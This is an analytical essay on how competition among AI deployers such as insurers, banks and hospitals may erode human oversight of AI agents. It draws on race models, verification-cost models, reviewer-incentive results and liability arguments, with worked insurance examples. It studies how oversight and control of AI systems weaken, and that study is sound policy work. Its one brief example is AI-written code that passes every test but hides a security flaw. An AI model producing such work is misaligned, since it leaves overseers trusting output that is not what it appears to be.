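# Competition among AI deployers and the erosion of oversight

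## Deployers, oversight and the fear of a race

An AI deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. Hospitals, banks, insurers, software firms and public agencies are deployers, and most of them buy the system from someone else. An AI developer builds and trains the model inside the system. Much writing on AI safety rests on the fear that developers racing to build the strongest model will each drop the precautions that slow them down. Deployers also have rivals, and their precautions cost money, but a conclusion about whether developers drop precautions under pressure can't be assumed to hold for deployers.

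The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes developers from deployers. In the European Commission's text, *Article 3* calls the developer a "provider" and defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority" for something other than private purposes. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer point out in *Global AI Governance* that a deployer can become a provider under the Act, with a provider's heavier duties, by putting its own name on a high-risk system or changing it significantly. The Act leaves unclear how much fine-tuning (further training of a bought model, often on the buyer's own data) has the same effect. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer conservatively estimate that building a model as capable as GPT-4, which is now several generations old, costs around $100 million. Few companies can pay that, so there are a handful of leading developers and a very large number of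 deployers.

### What the deployer controls

Allianz uses AI agents in Australia to process small insurance claims. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. When a storm cuts the power and the food in a fridge spoils, the householder can file a claim online for less than 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes how seven agents then share the work. One plans it and one handles data security. Four others check the policy, the weather that day, signs of fraud and the amount due. The last writes a summary for a human employee, who decides whether to pay. The agents finish their part in less than five minutes, and Allianz reports that processing and settlement time has fallen by 80%.

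Oversight means that people check and approve what an AI system does and keep the power to stop or correct it. It is one kind of safeguard, which is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. The insurer controls several forms of oversight. It sets the agent's permissions, including whether the agent can only recommend a payment or also make one, and up to what sum. It decides which cases a person reviews before the decision takes effect, how many reviewers to employ, and how well to train them. It can also stop the agent, reverse its actions, or take it out of service permanently.

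Staffing is easy to overlook because a review step can formally remain in place long after it has stopped catching problems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents work faster than people can follow. Reviewers grow to trust the output, tire of approval requests and begin approving by reflex. This can happen well before any visible failure.

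The developer makes none of these choices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is building claims agents with Allianz for motor and health insurance, and there too Allianz employees take over the sensitive or very complex cases. Oversight also varies within a company. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, while the system passed cases it was uncertain about to human experts. These accounts are good evidence of how much a deployer can choose, but weaker evidence of how well the checks work, because a company is describing its own checks.

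### The race among developers

The argument about developers has three premises. The first company to build a sufficiently powerful system gains much more than any of the others. Time, money and computing power used for safety cannot also be used for speed. And if the system turns out to be dangerous, it harms everybody, including careful rivals. A company that slows down therefore bears the full disadvantage of doing so but gets only part of the benefit, and a less careful competitor may create the danger anyway.

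*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) first put this argument in mathematical form. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

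Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level and *e* is the enmity between teams. But with *n* teams, the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With half the enmity, two teams return to full safety, while five still run a 60% risk.

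Some of the model's other results are less intuitive. Teams that know their own or each other's capabilities run more risk than teams that know neither. Extra teams usually add danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. The key quantity is *µ*, which measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When *µ* is high, cutting corners gains a team little, so teams mostly don't do it.

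*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental work. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed, even if the total stays the same, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Past a critical number, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI now has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), where she teaches, that a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe along with everyone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

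Researchers disagree about how much the prospect of a shared catastrophe deters racing. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a larger catastrophe deters nobody, because the harm appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out when each decides on its timing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion by modelling two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Both firms race when the risk is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The results differ because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's restraint lowers the danger it faces itself, since that danger depends on how far the leading firm has run ahead of safety. Their result weakens when firms can hide progress for a while, as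 developers do with models they have not released.

Heads of AI firms and outside experts both take the fear of a race seriously. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and that the heads of rival firms, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 risks. The specialists rated "competitive dynamics" among the most severe and gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changes. But they were given a definition limited to competition "by AI developers or state-like actors", which leaves out deployers, such as an insurer trying to settle claims faster than its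 rivals.

### What is different about deployers

Competition among deployers differs most from a race in its prize. An insurer that automates its claims a year before its rivals may have a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in customers or data from adopting first. But it does not win the insurance market permanently, because customers choose again when their policies come up for renewal.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competing developers and separates the contest for the prize from the harm that each imposes on the rest. In his illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If speed no longer helps to win the prize but the labs still ignore the harm to others, the stretch takes 55 months and the probability falls to 12%. A common rule for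 all three would bring it to 6%, so the prize explains about 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. But if each lab is first made to count the full hazard of its own research, with the prize still in place, the probability falls only to 33%, and the prize then explains 39% of the gap. Either way, labs with only one of these two reasons to hurry move much more slowly than labs with both. Deployers mostly have only one, because they lack the single prize but much of the harm from their mistakes still falls on other people.

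There are also far more deployers than frontier developers. In the race models, extra competitors tend to make outcomes worse, but that result depends on the prize, since a team with a small chance of winning has little to lose by taking risks. An insurer with 2% of the market still has its own customers to lose. The more direct problem for deployers is that their number makes agreement difficult. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits for frontier AI, but the world's insurers, hospitals and banks could not all meet to negotiate a similar agreement.

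Many of a deployer's decisions are reversible. An insurer can switch off an agent that refuses too many claims and pay the claimants late, whereas a hospital cannot undo a wrong dose in the same way. Even in insurance, reversibility has a limit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that overseers need. A firm that has dismissed its claims handlers, or let their skills decline, cannot restore a working review step in a week.

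Finally, deployers in the same trade tend to use the same few models. None of them can get far ahead by having a better model, so they compete on price, speed and possibly how much they check the model's output before it reaches the customer. A flaw in a shared model also affects all of them at once, which leaves dissatisfied customers with nowhere better to go. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of joint ruin produces restraint, but deployers don't face that prospect. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim doesn't put its rivals out of business, so fear of a common disaster gives it little reason to hold back.

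### Firms compete for customers, governments for firms

Two kinds of competition could weaken a deployer's oversight. Firms compete for customers, and a check that takes money or time raises the price or lengthens the wait. Governments may also set rules partly in response to one another to attract or keep business, which is called regulatory competition. A firm engages in regulatory arbitrage when it moves an activity to wherever the rules or their enforcement are lighter.

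Competition among deployers and weaker oversight need not go together. Insurers can compete hard for customers in a country whose rules on claims never change, and a public agency with no competitors can lose its safeguards because its government wants to look welcoming to business. Governments have unusual influence over deployers. Most countries are what Hacker and colleagues call "deployer states", with no major developer of their own. Such a state can write rules for a foreign developer but will struggle to enforce them, whereas it can enforce rules on a bank or hospital within its borders. The rules it can enforce are therefore also the ones it can use in bargaining.

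### A test for any single check

A deployer that cares only about profit will keep a check when

*harm avoided × share of harm borne > cost of the check + profit lost on customers who leave because of it.*

The share of harm borne is the fraction of the damage from a failure that the deployer itself suffers, through losses, liability or a worse reputation. The rest is an externality, meaning harm from a decision to people other than the one who made it.

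In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI agent gets 2% of claims wrong, a human reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each uncaught error does $1,000 of harm. Reviewing every claim prevents an average of $16 of harm per claim (0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000). The insurer bears a quarter of the harm, so review saves it $4 per claim. Review costs $3 per claim, so the insurer keeps it.

Now suppose that review slows the service down and a rival pays within minutes. One customer in ten leaves, at a margin of $20 each, which comes to $2 per case. The insurer is now comparing $4 with $5, and the review goes. Society has given up $16 of avoided harm to save $3 of a reviewer's time, a loss of $13 a case. The lost $2 does not enter that sum, because the rival collects it. (The claimants' time ought to enter it and doesn't, so $13 is somewhat too high if they care about waiting.)

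Customers might also prefer an insurer that has a person check each claim. If this brings in 5% more customers, the insurer gains $1 a case, the net cost of review drops to $2, and the insurer keeps the review. Such customers may well exist. *Insurers are bullish on AI, but policyholders want a human on standby* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports a study in which policyholders were content to use AI for general questions, but trust fell to 45% for filing a claim.

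On the same figures, competition causes only part of the damage. With no rivals, this insurer would drop the review once the agent's error rate fell below 1.5%, because a quarter of the harm avoided would then be worth less than $3. For society, the review is worth its cost down to an error rate of 0.375%, so between those two rates even a monopolist drops a check worth keeping. Losing customers to a faster rival raises the insurer's threshold from 1.5% to 2.5%, and only the reviews dropped between those two rates are due to competition. Below 0.375%, the review costs more than the harm it prevents, so dropping it makes sense for society too.

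A deployer can also weaken a check without removing it, and public descriptions of the process may stay the same. If the insurer halves its staff and the overloaded reviewers catch 50% of errors instead of 80%, each review prevents $10 of harm instead of $16.

Whether customers leave depends on what rivals do. Suppose two identical insurers both review their claims. Neither loses customers to the other, and each is $1 a case better off than if neither reviewed. But the first to stop saves $3 a case, suffers $4 of extra harm and takes $2 of profit from the other, for a net gain of $1. The other then does better by stopping too, and both end up $1 a case worse off than when they started. This is a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safeguards because their rivals have, until all are worse off. If customers move towards the checked service instead, competition can lead rivals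 to raise their safeguards in turn, which is called a race to the top.

People who expect competition to erode oversight think deployers bear a small share of the harm and lose many customers to faster rivals. Optimists expect lawsuits and reputation to make that share large, or expect customers to move to more careful deployers. A third view is that models are becoming so accurate that many checks will soon prevent too little harm to justify their cost, in which case their disappearance would not be evidence of a race. Governments can change these incentives directly. Liability raises the share of harm that deployers bear, and a minimum standard that requires every deployer to carry out a review prevents them from losing customers to rivals that would otherwise skip it. A government that wants to attract insurers can weaken either measure.

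## The case that competition wears oversight down

People who expect oversight to erode argue that having AI do a task gets cheaper every year, while having a person check the result does not. Checking therefore makes up a growing share of the cost of each piece of work, and a deployer that keeps checking looks slow and expensive next to one that has stopped.

### Cheap to do, expensive to check

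Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this difference into an economic model. For every task they compare a cost to automate with a cost to verify. The cost to automate is what a firm pays to have AI do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what the firm pays for a person to establish that the result is right. It equals

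*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *S* is the reviewer's experience and *t* is the delay before a mistake shows itself. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out that a start-up was a bad bet. The delay matters even if reading the file takes ten minutes, because whoever approves it stays responsible until the outcome is clear. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can often foresee the outcome. But experts are scarce, and if twice the experience commands more than twice the wage, the better reviewer also costs more per case.

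A firm automates a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage. It verifies the result when doing so costs less than *B*, the most it will pay to check that task. These are separate decisions, so a firm may automate a task that it won't pay to verify. A reviewer can check an insurance claim for spoiled food in a fridge within minutes by looking up the policy and the weather. But if AI forecasts whether an injured worker will ever return to work, nobody will know for years whether the forecast was right.

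Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will use AI for such tasks anyway, because the saving is immediate and much of the later harm lands on others. They write the unverified remainder as

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of AI work that firms deploy and *s* is the share of it that people can affordably verify. The term *τ*, alignment, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI does what people intended. With 100 units of work, a verified share of 75% and an alignment of 0.9, the remainder is 2.5. It is hard to notice because it resembles good work. One of their examples is software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw.

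They expect the remainder to grow, partly because automation removes the work that trains reviewers. Junior staff used to gain experience on routine cases, which AI now handles. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill:

*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*).

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is the rate at which people learn from failures, and *γ* is the rate at which unused skill fades. If *φ* is ten times *γ*, people must handle half the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, but 91% when it fails 1% of the time. A better AI produces fewer failures to learn from, so people need more practice without it. With an AI that fails 1% of the time, radiologists would have to read more than nine scans in ten without its decisive help. A department that followed this rule would give up most of what the AI saves.

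Reviewing the AI's answers is a poor substitute for that practice. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers of scans gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong.

Firms could also use a second AI system to check the first one's work, at very little cost. Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with similar designs tend to miss the same errors, so the share of work that counts as verified may rise while reliability falls.

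The model's most doubtful assumption is that verification stays expensive. Some work has never been expensive to verify. As Catalini and colleagues themselves point out, a mathematical proof can be hard to find but easy to check. Better monitoring can also shorten the delay before an error shows. The model fits deployers best where mistakes surface late and only an expert could have caught them sooner.

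### How much a deployer chooses to check

Each deployer in the model chooses a level of checking effort *v* at a cost *κ*(*v*). Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, as it would if the firm started with the easiest errors to find. Increasing the deployers' total effort *V* raises the verified share *s* for everyone, because one firm's checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge that others can use.

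One more unit of effort raises the verified share by ∂*s*/∂*V*. Since the remainder is (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*, it shrinks by (1 − *τ*)*L* ∂*s*/∂*V*, and that is the benefit to society. The deployer counts only a fraction *θ* of this benefit. It adds effort until the next unit costs as much as the benefit it counts:

*κ′*(*v*) = *θ*(1 − *τ*)*L* ∂*s*/∂*V*.

*κ′*(*v*) is the cost of the next unit of effort. A planner who cared about everybody would set *θ* at 1. A deployer that bears only part of the harm has a smaller *θ*, which lowers the right-hand side. Because *κ′* rises with effort, the two sides are then equal at a lower *v*, so the deployer checks too little.

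Suppose, for illustration, that *κ*(*v*) = 5*v*², so the marginal cost of effort is 10*v*. As before, there are 100 units of work and alignment is 0.9. If each unit of effort adds 0.5 to the verified share, its benefit to society is 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 = 5, of which the deployer counts 5*θ*. The deployer chooses the effort at which 10*v* = 5*θ*, so *v* = *θ*/2. Deployers that bear all the harm choose an effort of 0.5, and those that bear a fifth of it choose 0.1. If the verified share starts at 50%, it rises to 75% with the higher effort but only 55% with the lower. The lower effort saves 1.2 in checking costs but adds 2 to the harm, leaving society 0.8 worse off.

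The fraction *θ* resembles the share of harm that a deployer bears, but it can be smaller. A deployer might bear all the harm from its own errors and still ignore the errors that its tools and experience would help other firms avoid. The model takes *θ* as given, so it cannot show whether competition lowers *θ*.

Competition enters the argument at a later step, which Catalini and colleagues describe in words but do not model. Customers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work won't pay extra for checking. A careful deployer must then absorb the cost of checking or raise its price and lose business. Eventually, most of the work still on sale is unchecked. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the used-car trade, where owners of good cars withdraw because they can't prove their cars' quality. For example, an insurer that has a person check each claim can attract customers by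 doing so only if they can see that the checks happen.

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) describes a hypothetical tax-filing program with no traceable owner, which might escape tax and so undercut its competitors. If customers see no difference in the service, programs with accountable owners lose the market.

### The price of an attentive reviewer

A firm can buy a reviewer's time but cannot observe the reviewer's attention, so it cannot buy checking as directly as the verification model assumes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, found that securing that attention becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer can approve everything and still have an almost perfect record.

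Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI errs with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes an effort catches some errors. If the firm pays for each correct result, effort raises the reviewer's pay only in the rare cases when the AI was wrong. The pay needed to sustain a given level of effort therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*.

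In the earlier example, the insurer's agent gets 2% of claims wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. If an inattentive reviewer would catch none, attention raises the chance of a correct result by 1.6 percentage points. If attention also costs the reviewer the equivalent of $1 a claim, the insurer must pay the reviewer $62.50 per correct claim to make it worthwhile. But each review prevents only $16 of harm, so even an insurer that bore all the harm would stop paying for attention. Society loses as a result, because the effort that prevents this harm costs only $1, and the rest of the payment is extra income for the reviewer. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, the required payment rises to $625 per correct claim.

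The result depends on how firms can pay reviewers. The model doesn't allow negative pay, but an insurer that could fine reviewers $62.50 for every missed error would create the same incentive without the enormous wage bill, though employers can rarely fine staff for honest mistakes. A large bonus for a long run without errors might also cost less than paying claim by claim. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay still rises without limit as the error rate *p* approaches zero, but for a reviewer indifferent to risk, their lower bound on pay under such schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, 1/*p* rises tenfold and its logarithm rises by half.

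Their own solution is for the firm to plant errors in a small fraction of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one caught. The reward for attention then depends on how many errors the firm plants, even if the AI makes very few. In the insurance example, planting errors in 5% of claims and paying $25 for each catch makes attention worth exactly the $1 it costs (0.05 × 0.8 × $25). Ordinary spot checks don't have this effect, because the AI gets nearly all the sampled cases right. The method works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. A firm can then keep its reviewers attentive at a limited cost, but whether it does depends on how much of the harm it bears.

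Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. But the best policy they identified was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. A deployer may therefore lose little if it stops reviewing cases where the AI is confident.

### From individual choices to a common norm

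Reliance on AI can also spread from one person to the next. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) considers users who either verify AI output where it matters or accept it by default. Accepting it is quicker, and one person's unchecked errors do little damage to the information everyone shares, but if most people accept output unchecked, nobody can rely on anybody else's work.

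Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected than if both did. A player does best by delegating while the other verifies, second best when both verify, third best when both delegate, and worst by verifying alone. The two identical insurers that each gained by dropping claims review face the same ranking.

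Hila calls the bad outcome "delegation lock-in". Once most people delegate, those who still verify produce less than everyone else and eventually stop verifying. Hila also describes two better outcomes: a persistent minority could keep verifying, or institutions could impose standards, such as a duty to disclose the use of AI and to show where material came from. Hila assumes the payoffs rather than measuring them, and the players are individuals. A firm can order its staff to check, so the dilemma applies to deployers only if competition leads firms to rank the outcomes as those individuals do.

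Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the argument furthest in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need weakens as AI takes over the work. Inside a company, the people who approve decisions become the slowest and most expensive part of the process. Companies that keep them lose ground to competitors that let AI decide, and after a while few companies still have people approving decisions.

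Competition can erode oversight even if no manager wants it to. In the verification model, a deployer checks too little because it calculates that doing so is in its interest, whereas here a manager may care a great deal about oversight and see the company shrink because of it. The AI doesn't have to malfunction either, since the concern is that people lose influence over institutions that no longer depend on them.

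Competition should favor companies that keep human approval when it saves more than it costs, but only if they survive long enough to benefit. A bank whose staff catch ruinous trades should outlast one that has dismissed such staff. But if ruinous trades are rare, the careless bank may earn higher profits for years before it makes one, and the careful bank may go out of business in that time.

### Which of these mechanisms need rivals

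Much of this would happen without any competition. A monopoly insurer that counts a fifth of the harm solves the same equation, so it also chooses an effort of 0.1. Catalini and colleagues model the verification budget of a single firm with no competitors, which weighs the cost of checking against its liability. They favour liability because more of it leads to a larger budget. The contracting paradox involves one employer and its reviewers, so it applies just as well to a public agency. Even Hila's dilemma can arise among colleagues who share a pool of documents and don't compete.

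The number of deployers affects *θ*, but this effect has little to do with rivalry. If one deployer's checking helps all the others, a firm formed by merging them all would receive the whole benefit. Hospitals on different continents don't compete for patients, yet each still has no financial reason to consider how its checking helps the others.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a distortion that does require competition, although their subject is jobs. Each of *N* firms decides what fraction of its tasks to automate. A firm saves an amount *g* on each automated task, but the dismissed worker then spends less, which costs the industry *d* in sales. The firms share those sales equally, so the one that dismissed the worker loses only *d*/*N*. It automates a fraction (*g* − *d*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *k* measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate.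 All the firms together would do best at (*g* − *d*)/*k*. The excess is

*d*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*,

which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, and dismissed workers recover 30% of their lost income. With the wage set at 1, *g* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.35. If *k* is also 1, a monopolist automates 35% of tasks, two firms automate 52.5% each, and five firms automate 63% each. With very many firms, the figure approaches 70%, twice the share that would be best for the firms collectively. They point out that most other explanations for excessive automation would also distort a single firm's choice.

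Oversight has the same structure wherever one firm's failure hurts its rivals. Suppose that wrongly refused claims make people distrust automated insurance in general, and that insurers together bear 20% of the total harm, all of it through this distrust. A monopolist would bear the full 20%, while each of ten equal insurers would bear 2%. With the figures used earlier, each insurer's checking effort would then fall from 0.1 to 0.01. If customers blame only the insurer at fault, that insurer bears the whole loss and the effect disappears.

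### What rivals add

The most direct effect of competition is that customers can leave. In the case of privacy, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* cites the UK competition authority's finding that firms make around 70% less revenue if they don't use behavioural advertising, which uses personal data to target each viewer, while their competitors do. Few firms could survive losing that much revenue.

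But the figure probably overstates the pressure on most AI deployers. Untargeted adverts are worth less to advertisers, so even a monopolist would lose some of the revenue. Also, the paying customers in that market are advertisers, who gain from the surveillance, whereas an insurer's errors hurt its own customers.

Rivals also narrow a firm's choices under the contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, lists three ways a rational firm might respond when keeping people attentive becomes too expensive. It can limit or delay its use of AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. A monopolist can choose freely among these, but a firm with rivals may lose customers if it delays or uses a worse system. That makes relying on the AI alone more attractive, unless the failures also drive customers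 away.

Firms also compete for staff. A firm that lets junior employees work through cases the AI could handle is paying for their training, and a competitor can then hire them. A monopolist would keep more of the benefit of that training, so competition may discourage firms from giving future reviewers the practice they need.

Finally, competition leaves deployers less profit to spend on oversight that doesn't pay for itself. At an error rate of 1%, the insurer's review costs $3 a claim, saves the insurer $2 and prevents $8 of harm in all. Dropping it would save the insurer a net $1 a claim, with or without rivals. An insurer that earns $20 a claim before that net cost can afford to keep the review because its managers think it right. If competition has cut that margin to 50 cents, keeping the review means losing 50 cents on every claim. A high margin doesn't make an insurer likely to keep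 the review, though, since a monopolist can just as easily pay the money to its shareholders, and its customers have nowhere else to go.

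## The case that competition spares or raises safeguards

Competition can also make deployers more careful. A firm whose AI fails may lose business to rivals, and late adopters can learn from early adopters' mistakes. Deployers also get some protection from the safeguards that developers build into the models they sell.

### Failures that hurt the deployer itself

Many AI systems do work that the deployer's income depends on. If an agent corrupts an online shop's stock records, the shop sells goods it doesn't have, and its customers can switch to another shop. The shop therefore bears most of the harm. Competition increases the shop's share of the harm, because a monopolist's customers would have to wait for the repair.

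A deployer doesn't need to bear all the harm to keep a check. In the insurance example, a review that prevents $16 of harm costs the insurer $5, counting lost customers, so the insurer keeps the review if it bears more than about 31% of the harm. An insurer that bore all the harm would keep reviewing claims until the delay drove away 65% of its customers.

A similar calculation applies to the decision to adopt AI in the first place. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, begin with a single firm that must decide when to release an AI technology that may be unsafe. If the technology is safe, the firm earns a profit, which they set at 1, and customers gain *C*. If it is unsafe, society suffers harm *D*, of which the firm pays *L*. The firm's incentives match society's when

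*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

The firm should bear the same fraction of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. If half the benefit goes to customers, a firm that pays for half the harm takes the right amount of care, while one that pays for all of it waits too long.

This result is less reassuring about checks that a firm could drop after adopting AI. For example, an insurer might stop having a person review claims. Policyholders might be paid sooner, but they already have insurance, so they would gain no new product whose benefits could offset the extra errors.

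Self-interest also fails as a safeguard when errors benefit the deployer. If an insurer's AI agent pays some claims twice, the insurer loses money and its accountants will probably notice. If the agent wrongly refuses the same number of claims, profits rise until enough claimants complain or sue. The insurer therefore has much less reason to look for wrongful refusals than for double payments.

Very large failures cause a different problem, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. If a firm worth $50 million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 million, but the firm's expected loss is $50,000. It bears only 5% of the harm, even with full legal liability.

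### Customers who ask for proof

A deployer can't charge more for being careful if its customers can't tell that it is. Business customers can check more easily than households because they buy in bulk and negotiate contracts, so they can demand records, a right to inspect and compensation for errors.

A contractor might process claims for several insurers at $20 a claim. If one client sends it 100,000 claims a year and insists that a person review each one, the contractor will agree, because the review costs $300,000 a year and the contract is worth $2 million. Other contractors then have to offer the same review to bid for that client's work, so competition raises the level of oversight.

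The kind of proof the client accepts matters a great deal. A log of approvals shows only that somebody clicked a button on every file. The client could learn more by planting errors itself, a method Yin, Su and Li propose for keeping reviewers attentive. If the planted errors are realistic and the contractor's staff catch 160 of 200, they probably catch about 80% of the real ones too. An overloaded team that catches half would find only about 100 of the planted errors. A householder with one claim can't run such a test, but published quality scores can supply some of the same information.

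Independent tests of the underlying models are also becoming available. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security start-up Gray Swan, lists safety results for each model. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public data on model safety come from the developers' own tests, and the tracker is meant partly to help businesses judge the risk of deploying a particular model. A client can use these results to question a contractor's choice of model, but not to check who reads the model's output or how carefully.

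The main weakness of customer demand is that business customers also bear only part of the harm. As the agent's error rate falls, an insurer will stop paying a contractor for reviews at the same point where it would have stopped paying its own staff for them, even if the reviews are still worthwhile for society. The contract gives the contractor only as much reason to protect claimants as the insurer already has.

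Customer demand should protect safeguards best when a failure would hurt the customer. A carmaker that buys brake parts designed with AI would face recalls and lawsuits if they failed, so it has good reason to ask who checked the design. An employer choosing health cover for its staff has less reason to ask how the insurer's AI agent treats their claims.

### Letting a rival go first

A firm may also decide to hold back and watch what happens to a rival. Choi and colleagues analyse this choice in the main part of their paper. They focus on firms that own the technology, but any two competitors deciding when to start using AI face a problem with a similar structure.

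The model has two identical firms, each with an AI technology that is unsafe with probability *λ*. In the first of two periods, each firm either deploys its technology or holds it back for beta testing, a trial before release. Deploying a technology reveals to both firms whether it is safe, and the firm that deployed it withdraws it before the second period if it isn't. Beta testing is less informative because it detects an unsafe technology only with probability *β*, and each firm sees only its own result. It never raises a false alarm.

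The correlation *ρ* measures how closely the two firms' risks are linked. At 0 the risks are independent, and at 1 the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. The first-mover advantage depends on *k*, the share of the market that an early deployer keeps if its rival enters in the second period. This share lies between one half and one.

A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe technology and pays *L* if the technology proves unsafe. If both firms are in the market, each gets half the profit or pays half the liability. The calculation is simplest when *ρ* = 1, *L* = 1 and both periods count equally. Each firm's expected payoff is then:

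- (2 − 3*λ*)/2 if both deploy in the first period
- (1 − *λ*)(1 + *k*) − *λ* if it deploys and its rival waits
- (1 − *λ*)(1 − *k*) if it waits and its rival deploys
- [(1 − *λ*) − *λ*(1 − *β*²)]/2 if both wait

A firm that waits while its rival deploys takes no risk, because it learns from the rival's experience whether its own technology is safe, but it gets only the smaller share of the market. If both firms wait, they rely on their tests, and an unsafe technology reaches the market unless both tests detect it, which they do with probability *β*².

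The following examples apply these formulas with *k* = 0.8, so an early deployer keeps 80% of the market.

| Chance that the technology is unsafe | Chance that a test detects it | Both deploy | Deploys alone | Waits while rival deploys | Both wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 90% | 0.130 | 0.176 | 0.084 | 0.155 | Both deploy |
| 60% | 90% | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.143 | Both deploy or both wait |
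| 63% | 75% | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.047 | Both wait |
| 75% | 90% | −0.125 | −0.300 | 0.050 | 0.054 | Both wait |

When the technology has a 58% risk of being unsafe, a firm earns more by deploying, whether or not its rival does. Deploying earns it 0.176 instead of 0.155 if the rival waits, and 0.130 instead of 0.084 if the rival deploys. Both firms therefore deploy and earn 0.130 each, although each would have earned 0.155 if both had waited. The firms lose little from this race to the bottom, but the public is much worse off, because the probability that an unsafe technology reaches the market is 58%, compared with 11% if both firms had tested first.

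At 60%, each firm wants to do what the other does. In the first period, a firm's expected loss is 0.2 if it deploys alone and 0.1 if both deploy. A firm that expects its rival to deploy will therefore deploy too, even though both would prefer to wait. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out" and find that it greatly widens the range of conditions in which a race to the bottom can occur.

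In the third row, the risk is higher and the test is less reliable, and competition has the opposite effect. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Each would like to learn from the other's experiment, so neither runs one, and both earn 0.047 instead of the 0.055 they would each earn if both deployed. At a risk of 75%, both firms wait again, but waiting now also maximizes their joint profit, so competition causes no distortion.

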